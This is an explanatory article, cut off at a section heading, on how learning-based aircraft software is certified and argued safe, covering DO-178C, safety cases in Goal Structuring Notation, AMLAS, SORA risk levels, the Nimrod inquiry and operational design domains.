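# Judging whether learning-based autonomous aircraft are ready to operate: evidence and safety cases

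## What is being judged, and why trained software does not fit the usual rules

An aircraft is learning-based if part of its software, called a learned component, gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules written by engineers. A learned component is usually a neural network, which is a large formula with internal numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers have built learned components for camera-based landing guidance, collision avoidance and air-combat manoeuvring. Before an aircraft that relies on one flies among other traffic, somebody has to judge that it is safe enough, and aviation's methods for making that judgement developed around hand-written software.

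A modest example is a runway-overrun warning system on an Embraer aircraft, for which Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, announced a special condition in December 2025. A special condition is a rule that an authority adds for one design where the general rules leave a gap. The Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) warns pilots in real time that the aircraft may not stop within the runway available, but it does not control the aircraft. Its calculations use multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network in which each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a fixed curve. Embraer chose them because they are fast and need little memory.

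The decision is only whether this warning, computed in this way, is dependable enough to have in this cockpit. The warning can fail in two ways. If it stays silent on a landing that will run off the end of the runway, the crew are no worse off than a crew without the system, unless they have come to rely on it. If it sounds on a good landing, they may break off a safe approach and fly another. An engineer can work this out without knowing anything about neural networks. The hard part is showing how rarely either error happens, across every runway, weight and wind in service, when nobody wrote the rule that turns those inputs into a warning.

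### Automated and learned are different properties

On November 30, 2026, Embraer announced that ANAC had certified its automatic take-off system, which the E195-E2 will be the first commercial aircraft to carry. According to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, the system engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position, then raises the nose and controls pitch and bank through the initial climb. The pilots still keep the aircraft on the runway centreline, with some automatic help, so the headline of Szondy's *World's first commercial airliner cleared for fully autonomous takeoff* (2026) overstates what the system does.

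*Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026) reports that existing standards assume a human pilot raises the nose at a predetermined speed, so ANAC first had to write a special condition for this system on how that speed may vary under software control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed its own conditions in October. *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these cover deviations caused by sensor accuracy and system tolerances, whereas the old rules allowed for differences in pilot technique. After an engine failure, the take-off distance with those deviations included may not exceed the distance in the flight manual. With both engines running, the system may not lengthen the take-off by more than 1%.

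These conditions concern sensors, tolerances, distances and handling, which suggests conventional software, though they do not prove that the system has no learned part. Either way, they show why ordinary automation can be analysed. An engineer can calculate the longest take-off from a few values, such as the largest speed-sensor error and the largest control delay, each taken from a component's specification.

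A neural network has no such short list, because its error at a given input depends on all the weights together and on which training examples lay nearby. How much this matters depends largely on the number of inputs. If a network has five numerical inputs, trying 20 values of each gives 3.2 million combinations, and a computer can test them all. An image from even a small camera has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so no grid of test points comes close to covering the possible images.

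### Where learned components sit, and whether they keep changing

Much of the early interest is in perception, where a network uses camera images to locate a runway or detect another aircraft. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* names complex algorithms and image processing as the industry's initial focus.

Machine learning is also used in collision avoidance, where the inputs are the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft and the output is an instruction such as "climb". According to the FAA, the newest family of these systems, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, while the older systems used an algorithm designed around scenarios. Neural networks can also shrink such a system to fit an aircraft's computer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses PYCASX, a collision-avoidance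 system with neural-network compression, as its test case.

Learning-based software can also be used for guidance and control, where its output moves the aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) lists autonomous flight control, along with collision avoidance, as a promising use that engineers do not yet know how to certify with confidence. There are fewer chances to catch a control error before it affects the flight path. Other software can check a camera-based estimate of the runway's position against satellite navigation before the aircraft acts on it, but a wrong elevator command takes effect at once unless something intercepts it.

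Wherever the component sits, its safety assurance depends on whether it still learns in service. A frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned AI", no longer changes once training has ended and the manufacturer has installed it. ROAAS uses frozen networks. The FAA uses "learning AI" for a model that adapts while it operates. The developer can do the safety work for a frozen model during design. The manufacturer may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version goes through safety assurance again, according to the FAA passage that Unmanned Airspace quotes. A model that changes in flight can't be assured this way because it has no fixed version to examine. According to the FAA's definitions, which JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* reproduces, the safety argument for such a model would have to cover the learning process itself.

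### Four decisions that people call "ready"

News reports use "ready to fly" for at least four decisions, which different people take on different evidence.

Permission for a test flight has the lowest requirements for the aircraft itself, because restrictions on the flight provide most of the safety. In the United States the FAA can issue an experimental certificate, European authorities issue a permit to fly, and armed services clear their own aircraft. A safety pilot who can take over, an empty test range and a limit on speed or height may make a flight safe enough even if the learned component fails often. A successful demonstration under these restrictions is therefore weak evidence that the aircraft can fly safely without them.

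Civil aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, starting with the authority in the manufacturer's own country, which for Embraer is ANAC. Its approval covers the aircraft type and every aircraft built to that design, but it does not bind other countries. Aviación al Día's *Embraer E-Jet E2 Aircraft Receive EASA Certification for ROAAS Technology* (2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certified ROAAS on the E-Jet E2 family in July 2026, after ANAC had approved it. Approval by foreign authorities can be slow. Embraer applied to amend the E195-E2's type certificate for the take-off system in December 2021, and the FAA published its proposed conditions almost five years later.

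Approval of an operation covers a particular operator, place and kind of flying. The authority that oversees the operator decides whether to grant it, and looks at crew training, maintenance, routes and procedures as well as the machine. Ryan notes that the FAA's take-off conditions would set certification standards but would not amount to approval for operational use. For many drones in Europe, this approval is the main check, since a national authority can authorise a specific operation based on a risk assessment, without a certificate for the design. Eding Yi adds, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), that a system may be able to choose a new route in flight but have no authority to do so.

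The armed service that will use a military aircraft decides whether to field it, through its own airworthiness and acquisition officials. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind civil aviation rules, exempts military aircraft, although states must still have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft. A commander may also accept a risk that no airline could, if the alternative is to send a crew. An air-combat program may therefore be fit to field by a military standard but far from meeting the standard for a civil certificate.

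### How severe, how often and how much rigour

Judging a civil design starts with its failure conditions, which are malfunctions or losses of function that engineers class by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it. Under the US rule for large aeroplanes, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. The rule sets looser limits for hazardous and major conditions. Sofema Aviation (2024) gives "extremely improbable" as an average probability of the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The customary figures and levels for airliners are as follows.

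| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; heavier crew workload, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
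| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | May be more frequent | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The target of one per billion flight hours comes from accident history and a rough guess about the number of ways an aircraft can fail. When regulators framed the rule, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. It is also specific to airliners, and the FAA has accepted about one per million hours for the smallest light aeroplanes. No test programme can fly a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years.

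Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, which software does not do. A software mistake is there from the first day and shows up whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Engineers have no accepted way to calculate how many mistakes remain, so the design assurance level in the last column is used instead. It sets how much rigour the developers must apply. The usual software standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

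A failure's class depends on the function, whatever technology performs it. If Embraer connected the output of the ROAAS networks to the brakes, a wrong output could do harm without any pilot acting on it, even though the networks had not changed. The engineers would have to reclassify the failure, probably as more severe, and a more severe class would require more evidence for the networks.

### The chain from requirement to code

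Most of the rigour in DO-178C goes into linking requirements to code and tests. Suppose engineers write the software for a runway overrun warning by hand. A system requirement states that the warning must sound if the stopping distance exceeds the runway left. A more detailed requirement gives the formula for that distance, which in its simplest form is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 70 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the distance is 1,225 metres. The engineers implement the calculation in a few lines of code and test those lines against the requirement.

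Reviewers follow the links in both directions to confirm that the code implements every requirement and that every line of code serves some requirement. They also measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the warning comes too late on wet runways, someone can find the line containing the deceleration, see that 2 is too high for a wet surface, and correct it.

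A neural network could do the same job. One with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and a single output has 3,151 adjustable numbers, and none of them is the deceleration. The code that runs the network is a few loops of multiplication and addition. Reviewers can easily trace it to a requirement ("multiply the inputs by the weights"), but the same code could run a network that did something else entirely. A handful of inputs will exercise every line, so full test coverage gives reviewers almost no information about how the network behaves. That behaviour depends on the weights, which were set during training to reduce the error on the training examples.

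SAE International, based in the United States, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, formally set out this problem in 2021. They had formed a joint group two years earlier that grew to more than 500 engineers, including regulators. The group's statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed existing software, hardware and system standards and assessed whether they are compatible with the way developers build learned components. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the group found these standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

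SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, summarizes three differences between conventional engineering and machine learning. First, conventional engineering starts from knowledge in the form of requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. Second, people design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it, but the design inside a trained model is not directly understandable. Third, conventional source code traces to functional requirements, while the low-level design that training produces does not.

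In a talk that February, the group's co-chairs, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021, *EUROCAE WG114*), had pointed out that developers often use machine learning for tasks that are hard to specify, such as detecting pedestrians. Nobody can fully describe what a runway looks like, so the training images serve as part of the specification. If the images were the only specification, no one could call them wrong, even if they all showed dry runways at noon. Some requirements must therefore be set independently of the data, so that engineers can check the data against them. Gabreau and colleagues also listed robustness to abnormal inputs and the weakness of explanations based on correlation as difficulties.

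Despite this serious break, requirements for the whole system still apply, as do ordinary checks on the code that runs the network. A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so it can be tested as a finished object. At level D, DO-178C does not call for a review of the detailed design or the source code, so a learned component of low criticality loses less of the usual assurance than one at level A. Trained software breaks the link between what the function must do and why the design does it. The higher levels put most of their emphasis on that link, and the group's draft standard goes no higher than level C.

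### What makes airspace dynamic

The other half of the judgement concerns the surroundings. Airspace is dynamic to the extent that conditions affecting the aircraft change while the aircraft stays the same. Some conditions change within seconds or minutes, such as when other traffic turns, a gust arrives, the sun enters the camera's view, or a radio link to a remote pilot fades. Others last for days, such as a crane beside the approach path or a closed stretch of runway, and may not be on the aircraft's maps. Procedures also change, such as when a controller switches the runway in use or an authority closes a block of airspace. Several of these changes can coincide, as in Yi's hypothetical case of an air taxi above a city when a thunderstorm blocks its route, communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor.

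System safety analysis already accounts for such things as "events", which Sofema Aviation (2023) defines as occurrences with an origin distinct from the aeroplane, including gusts, icing, lightning, runway conditions, bird strikes and the condition of communication and navigation services. In a conventional analysis, an event typically matters because it combines with a failure, as when the brakes lose pressure on an icy runway. With a learned component, an event can lead to the same accident even when every sensor and computer on board works as its maker intended. For example, low sun on wet concrete can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the network may then place the runway edge several metres from where it is. The analysis must therefore include how often such light occurs, as well as how often parts break. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) includes an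 appendix of accepted probabilities for environmental factors and flight conditions, but the developer has to establish how often glare will cause a particular network to make such an error.

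## How a safety case is structured

A safety case sets out the argument that an aircraft is safe enough, together with the supporting evidence. The argument is needed because a measurement, such as how often low sun causes landing-camera errors, doesn't by itself show whether the aircraft is safe enough. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* ties a safety case to a given use in a given environment, so nobody can make one for a drone in general.

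The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, following the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing did the same after fatal accidents (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). In these industries the regulator sets a goal, and the developer or operator chooses how to meet it. That freedom matters for a learned component because it lacks the trace from requirement to code that DO-178C relies on. The developer may offer other evidence but must explain why it is enough.

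### The parts of the argument

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this drone avoids other aircraft acceptably well on survey flights". The context specifies which drone, which flights and what counts as acceptable. Sub-claims break the top claim into pieces small enough to test, and the strategy is the explanation of why those pieces together are enough to support the top claim. Test results, analyses and records are the evidence for the lowest-level sub-claims. An assumption is a statement the developer relies on without supporting it.

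A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. If the claim is that a drone detects other aircraft, a recording in which its camera missed a glider is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. If every test flight took place under a clear sky, the drone may still detect aircraft against cloud, but the tests are little evidence that it does.

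### A small argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN's name for a claim is a "goal" and for an item of evidence a "solution". Each kind of element has its own shape, and arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it. Written out in words, a small invented argument for a drone that detects other aircraft by camera could look like this:

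- Goal G1: the drone avoids other aircraft acceptably well on survey flights.
- Context C1: survey flights take place by day, in good visibility, over farmland and below 120 metres.
- Context C2: "acceptably well" means that near collisions happen at most 66% as often as they would without the avoidance system.
- Assumption A1: the drone and the other aircraft approach each other at no more than 80 metres per second.
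- Strategy S1: follow an encounter from detection to manoeuvre, then add any near collisions that the manoeuvres cause.
- Goal G2: the camera and its neural network detect the other aircraft at 1,200 metres or more in at least 80% of encounters. Solution Sn1: recordings of staged encounters.
- Goal G3: after such a detection, the drone gets clear within 15 seconds in at least 90% of encounters. Solution Sn2: flight tests of the manoeuvre.
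- Goal G4: for every 100 near collisions that would happen without the system, its manoeuvres cause at most 5 new ones. Solution Sn3: simulated traffic.

Two aircraft closing at 80 metres per second cover 1,200 metres in 15 seconds, which is why G2 and G3 contain those numbers. In 100 encounters that would end in a near collision without the system, the drone detects the other aircraft in time in at least 80 and gets clear in at least 72, leaving at most 28 near collisions. The 5 new near collisions bring the total to at most 33. Dividing that by 100 gives the risk ratio, the standard measure of an avoidance system, which is at most 0.33, half the limit of 0.66.

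This form lets a reviewer see which parts of the argument depend on which others. If a military jet crosses the farmland and closes at 250 metres per second, A1 is false and the drone has less than 5 seconds, however good its camera is. If the staged encounters all used one white aeroplane against blue sky, a reviewer can attach an undercutting defeater to Sn1. The developer could then record more encounters or narrow C1. In a real case, C1 would refer to an operational design domain with exact parameters and ranges.

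GSN also has a small square, called an assurance claim point, that links an element to a separate argument about how far to trust that element. For Sn1, the separate argument would give the reasons for trusting the recordings, such as the calibration of the range measurements. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, favours this separation because mixing the safety argument with arguments about trust makes a case long and its account of the hazards hard to find.

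### AMLAS: six stages for a learned component

Sn1 is not enough to support G2, because a few dozen staged encounters cannot represent every aircraft, background and lighting condition. The argument also has to cover how the developer trained the network and on what data. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a GSN pattern for each of AMLAS's six stages, with blanks for the developer to fill in.

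| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the allocated requirements. Stages 2 to 6 supply the rest |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements correctly express the allocated ones | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justification of the data requirements; checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
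| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data not used in development | Independent test results; formal proofs where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its allocated requirements once installed | Check of the hardware and software platform; integration tests; arrangements for monitoring |

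Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. In stage 1, they derive three requirements from the car's braking and the road layout. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each real sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

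Stage 2 turns these into something a developer can measure on a set of images. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it locates them. The score must be at least 0.90 and must not fall below that across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which give 1,728 combinations.

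This translation is the weakest step in the example. The original requirement applies to every sign, but the score is an average over many. A detector that always missed the same 5% of signs and found the rest perfectly could score about 0.95 and pass, yet a car approaching one of the missed signs would never detect it. For the drone, an average over all aircraft types could also hide a complete failure to detect gliders. Paterson and colleagues do require a justification for the 0.90 threshold, and they list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question for the method.

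The later stages produce more concrete records. In stage 3 the developers find that their images come from Germany and remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also find too few examples of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. They keep separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification, and the development team must not see the verification set. In stage 4 they record why they chose their network and training method.

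In stage 5, the developers test the finished model on deliberately difficult images, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. In stage 6, they install it on the car's computer, which needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely. The installed model therefore differs slightly from the one that passed verification, so they repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

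AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn offline from labelled examples, so it fits camera-based detection better than air-combat manoeuvring, which networks usually learn by trial and error in simulation. In its best-documented aerospace use, a York team completed all six stages for a satellite that detects wildfires.

### Attaching the component to the aircraft and its operation

AMLAS assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. A separate argument about the whole system has to support that assumption, and York has a companion method, SACE, for making it. Habli and colleagues show how the two methods fit together. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both inside and outside its intended conditions. The argument then addresses each hazard and produces safety requirements for each part of the system, including the learned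 one. If a navigation service has equipment both in the aircraft and on the ground, each may need its own system argument.

In the drone example, the component's top claim is G2, and its figure of 1,200 metres came from the aircraft's manoeuvring performance. If the operator fits a heavier payload and the drone then needs 20 seconds to get clear, the network must detect traffic at 1,600 metres. The network's weights, data and test results have not changed, and the AMLAS argument is as sound as before, but it no longer supports G1.

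Other parts of the case depend on the operator. A1 holds only if the operator avoids low-flying military routes, and C1 holds only if crews cancel flights in poor visibility. Hawkins marks these parts with "operational claim points", where the developer states what the operator will have to show. Some of that evidence, such as training records and audits, does not exist until the aircraft is in use.

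In *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, an early example from NASA's Ames Research Center, Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011) built part of a preliminary safety case for a real unmanned aircraft, the Swift. Their argument ran from the whole aircraft through the flight software and autopilot to the control of the ailerons, the surfaces that bank the wings. They wrote the upper levels by hand and generated the lowest automatically from mathematical proofs about the code. Such proofs are seldom available when the lowest level covers a neural network, so the AMLAS evidence would have to take their place.

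### Monitors, changes and newer kinds of argument

Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote a set of argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2021. The templates use the Claims, Argument, Evidence notation, which is similar in purpose to GSN. Its main refinement is the side claim, which justifies a step in the reasoning. Under G1, a side claim would be that detection, manoeuvre and new conflicts cover every way the drone can have a near collision. The drone argument lacks evidence for this claim, which may be false because a drone could lose power halfway through a manoeuvre.

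Adelard's template for a safety monitor divides the monitor into three guards, for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. On the drone, these could detect fog, a failed camera and an implausible jump in another aircraft's estimated position. A side claim has to justify that the three guards together are enough. The network could miss an aircraft without triggering any of them if the air is clear, the camera works and the output looks normal. The underlying difficulty, according to Habli and colleagues, is that a monitor in service rarely has a true answer to compare with an image classifier's output.

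The template for change over time assumes that a learned system will probably need updates. It has separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developer implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. Even if a retrained network passed every test, an accident could still happen if the maintenance crew loaded the wrong file. Bloomfield and colleagues also list likely defeaters for each template as a starting point for developers. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for more.

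Work from 2025 and 2026 widens the range of arguments in a safety case. In Habli and colleagues' scheme, the system argument sits beneath an ethical argument, which includes the claim that no group bears a system's risk without getting any of its benefit. People who live under a delivery drone's route but never order anything could challenge that claim, even if their chance of injury is very low.

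In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort claims, arguments and evidence into types. They argue that classical safety cases assume stable, fully specified systems, but that developers discover much of what a generative AI model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update it without notice. A frozen network in an aircraft avoids unannounced updates but still lacks a full specification.

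A comparative argument, one of Lee and colleagues' types, is that a system is safe because it is no worse than an existing one. The wildfire satellite's developers used one for false alarms, setting the limit at the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. For the drone, the obvious comparison is with a pilot looking out of the window. That would require measuring how often pilots miss other aircraft, and if they miss many, "no worse than a pilot" is a weak claim.

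### How type certification and SORA differ

Civil type certification relies much less on an argument by the applicant than a safety-case approach does. The regulator and the applicant agree which rules apply to the design, including any special conditions, such as ANAC's for the runway-overrun warning. The applicant then uses an agreed method to show compliance with each rule. The regulator is responsible for the claim that an aircraft meeting all the rules is safe enough, and bases it on decades of experience with accidents and amendments to the rules. An alternative called Overarching Properties would let applicants argue more directly that software has the qualities that matter.

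In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make their own safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority considers this workable because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying varies much more, so the UK requires a single safety case covering the aircraft, its people and its surroundings. A drone with a learned component is in some ways closer to the military situation, because a change of route or season can expose its camera to conditions missing from its training data. According to Denney and colleagues, the FAA's interim guidance on unmanned aircraft also treated a safety case as an alternate way to meet the requirements for operational approval.

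For many drone operations, especially in Europe, the usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it and released version 2.5 in 2024. SORA begins with a ground risk class, a number that rises with the drone's size and speed and with the population density below. The operator can lower this number with measures such as a parachute. The air risk class depends mainly on the airspace and runs from "a", where an encounter with another aircraft is very unlikely, to "d". Together the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI.

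| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Suppose the survey drone is 2.5 metres across and flies at up to 30 metres per second. Over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, its ground risk class is 4, and a well-tested parachute lowers it to 3. Uncontrolled airspace at low height over countryside normally has air risk b, so the level is II. If the operator extends the route over a town with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the ground risk class becomes 6, or 5 with the parachute. The air risk becomes c and the level rises to IV.

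The level determines how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as design, maintenance, crew training and weather limits. For each objective, SORA sets how good the measure must be and how well the operator must prove it (the assurance). Low assurance generally requires only a declaration by the operator. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence, and at high assurance a competent third party checks that evidence. At level II most objectives have low requirements or none, while at level IV most have medium requirements.

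The air risk class also sets a target for avoiding other aircraft. The risk ratio may be at most 0.66 for class b, 0.33 for class c and 0.1 for class d. C2 therefore uses the figure for farmland. Over the town, the same drone's risk ratio of up to 0.33 would only just meet the target, leaving no margin for error in the tests.

SORA gives the operator a ready-made argument and a required strength of evidence for each part of it. But none of its 17 objectives is specific to trained software, so an operator who needs medium assurance for a camera-based detector still has to work out what evidence would justify that level. An AMLAS argument could set out that evidence. SORA does not cover operations with a final ground risk class above 7, which generally need a certified aircraft.

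### The Nimrod and the case for a conclusion already reached

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

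*The Nimrod Review* (2009), from an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, harshly criticized that work. The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the errors. The drafters recorded that the compartment had fire detection and suppression, but it had neither. They wrote that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, although crews used it routinely in flight. They put the chance of a fuel coupling leak at one in a million flying hours, although records showed about 30 such leaks a year as early as 1988. When the contractor delivered its reports, 40% of the hazards were still open.

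The inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, attributed much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. People who already believe a conclusion tend to collect support for it and stop looking, which is called confirmation bias. Critics of safety cases, most prominently the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that the method encourages this bias because the developer begins by writing down that the system is safe.

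Haddon-Cave (2017) gave the same warning about GSN in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. GSN diagrams start with the desired conclusion at the top, and he had seen some that were yards long. Templates carry a similar risk, because a developer who fills in every blank in the AMLAS patterns will have a document that looks complete even if nobody thought hard about what the camera might miss.

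Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. Researchers have since concentrated on three remedies: defeaters, independent review and explicit statements of confidence.

Hawkins makes the search for defeaters part of writing the argument. After adding each level, the developer looks for serious challenges to it. The developer may rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence, place a requirement on the operator, or set up monitoring. In his insulin pump example, the developer finds a report of allergic reactions, which were missing from the list of hazards, and adds a claim about them. On the Nimrod, the same exercise would probably have exposed the problem with the leak figure if a maintenance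 engineer had taken part, since the fleet's records already contained contrary evidence.

The method works less well if the developers answer their own challenges too easily. In another of Hawkins's illustrations, a challenger objects that a structured brainstorm is a poor way to find every threat. The objection is dismissed because standards recommend them. This shows that the approach is respectable, but it gives little reason to think this particular brainstorm found every threat.

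Independent review can miss such answers. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still passed. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits tended to examine the process and neglect the substance. A reviewer of a learned component needs enough skill and access to test the model. The separate verification data in AMLAS help because a better-written document cannot improve a network's performance on unseen images. The benefit depends on who chooses the images, because a reviewer who accepts the developer's choice may miss the same problems the developer missed.

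Stating confidence openly makes doubts harder to hide. If a top claim needs ten sub-claims, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% when the doubts are independent. Denney and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities, to measure confidence in part of the Swift's argument. But the inputs are often expert judgements, and the people who already believed the Nimrod was safe would presumably have entered high probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as very much a research topic.

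These remedies only partly answer the objection. Hawkins has illustrated his method on a simple example but has yet to validate it on a complex system. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge the criticism that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The remedies also suit the Nimrod's errors better than a neural network's. An engineer could have opened the compartment and seen that it had no fire detector. But an engineer can learn that the drone's camera misses white gliders against cloud only by thinking of that combination and testing it, or by waiting for it to happen in flight.

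## Stating the conditions in which the system may operate

Every argument that an aircraft is ready depends on a list of the conditions that matter, because a claim like "the drone detects other aircraft in 80% of encounters" has no meaning until someone specifies the encounters. An engineer will test the drone's camera on white gliders against cloud only if the list includes aircraft colour and background. Context C1 in the drone's safety case states the conditions in one line: by day, in good visibility, over farmland and below 120 metres. A crew can use that line to decide whether to fly today, but the people who train the network can't tell from it how many hazy images they need or whether farmland under snow counts.

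### From a concept of operations to a design domain

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has worked out how to derive exact conditions for a system's neural networks from a general description of the system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* uses PYCASX, the collision-avoidance system with neural-network compression, as the example.

The first step is to write a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what and how, in language a pilot can follow. PYCASX, for example, warns pilots of an imminent collision and advises a manoeuvre as a last resort. It operates in European class C airspace, where aircraft fly under instrument or visual rules. Both aircraft must carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position and speed. The pilots follow the advice if they judge that they can do so safely.

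The operational domain turns this description into conditions for the whole system. The DLR team limited operation to altitudes of 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute and at most 0.06 other aircraft per square nautical mile. They excluded terrain, structures and adverse weather. They also required the aircraft to be able to climb or descend at 2,000 feet per minute, so that it could follow advice to do so.

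The operational design domain covers only the learned component. In PYCASX, neural networks choose the advice, while conventional software finds the other aircraft and runs the display. For the networks that give vertical advice, the team replaced latitude, longitude and absolute altitude with the difference in altitude, because a conflict at 20,000 feet has the same geometry as one at 30,000. The networks handle conflicts up to 60 seconds away. In that time, two aircraft each moving vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute close a gap of 10,000 feet, so the difference in altitude ranges from −10,000 to +10,000 feet.

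A design domain also needs details that no operator would write down, such as delays and sensor errors. The team followed earlier research in assuming that pilots react in 0 seconds and that GPS has no error. Taken literally, the assumption about reaction time puts every flight with a human pilot outside the domain. Avoidance systems in service allow about five seconds for the pilot's first response. An aircraft due to climb at 2,000 feet per minute loses 167 feet of separation in that time, which is more than the 100 feet of vertical separation usually used to define a near mid-air collision.

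In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA separates the two domains because descriptions of a whole system lack the detail that developers need to choose data. Car makers use "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle, which causes some confusion.

The phrase "foreseeable operating conditions" comes from airworthiness rules and covers whatever a competent person could expect the aircraft to meet, regardless of the developer's preferences. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the operational domain as a specification of all such conditions. The DLR framework lets a system's function and design narrow that domain. For example, thunderstorms over Europe are foreseeable, but the PYCASX domain excludes adverse weather. The framework then requires the crew to switch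 the system off or not use it, at a time when aircraft are leaving their usual routes to avoid the storm. A developer who excludes a foreseeable condition must therefore still explain what happens when the aircraft meets it.

### Ranges, distributions and dependencies

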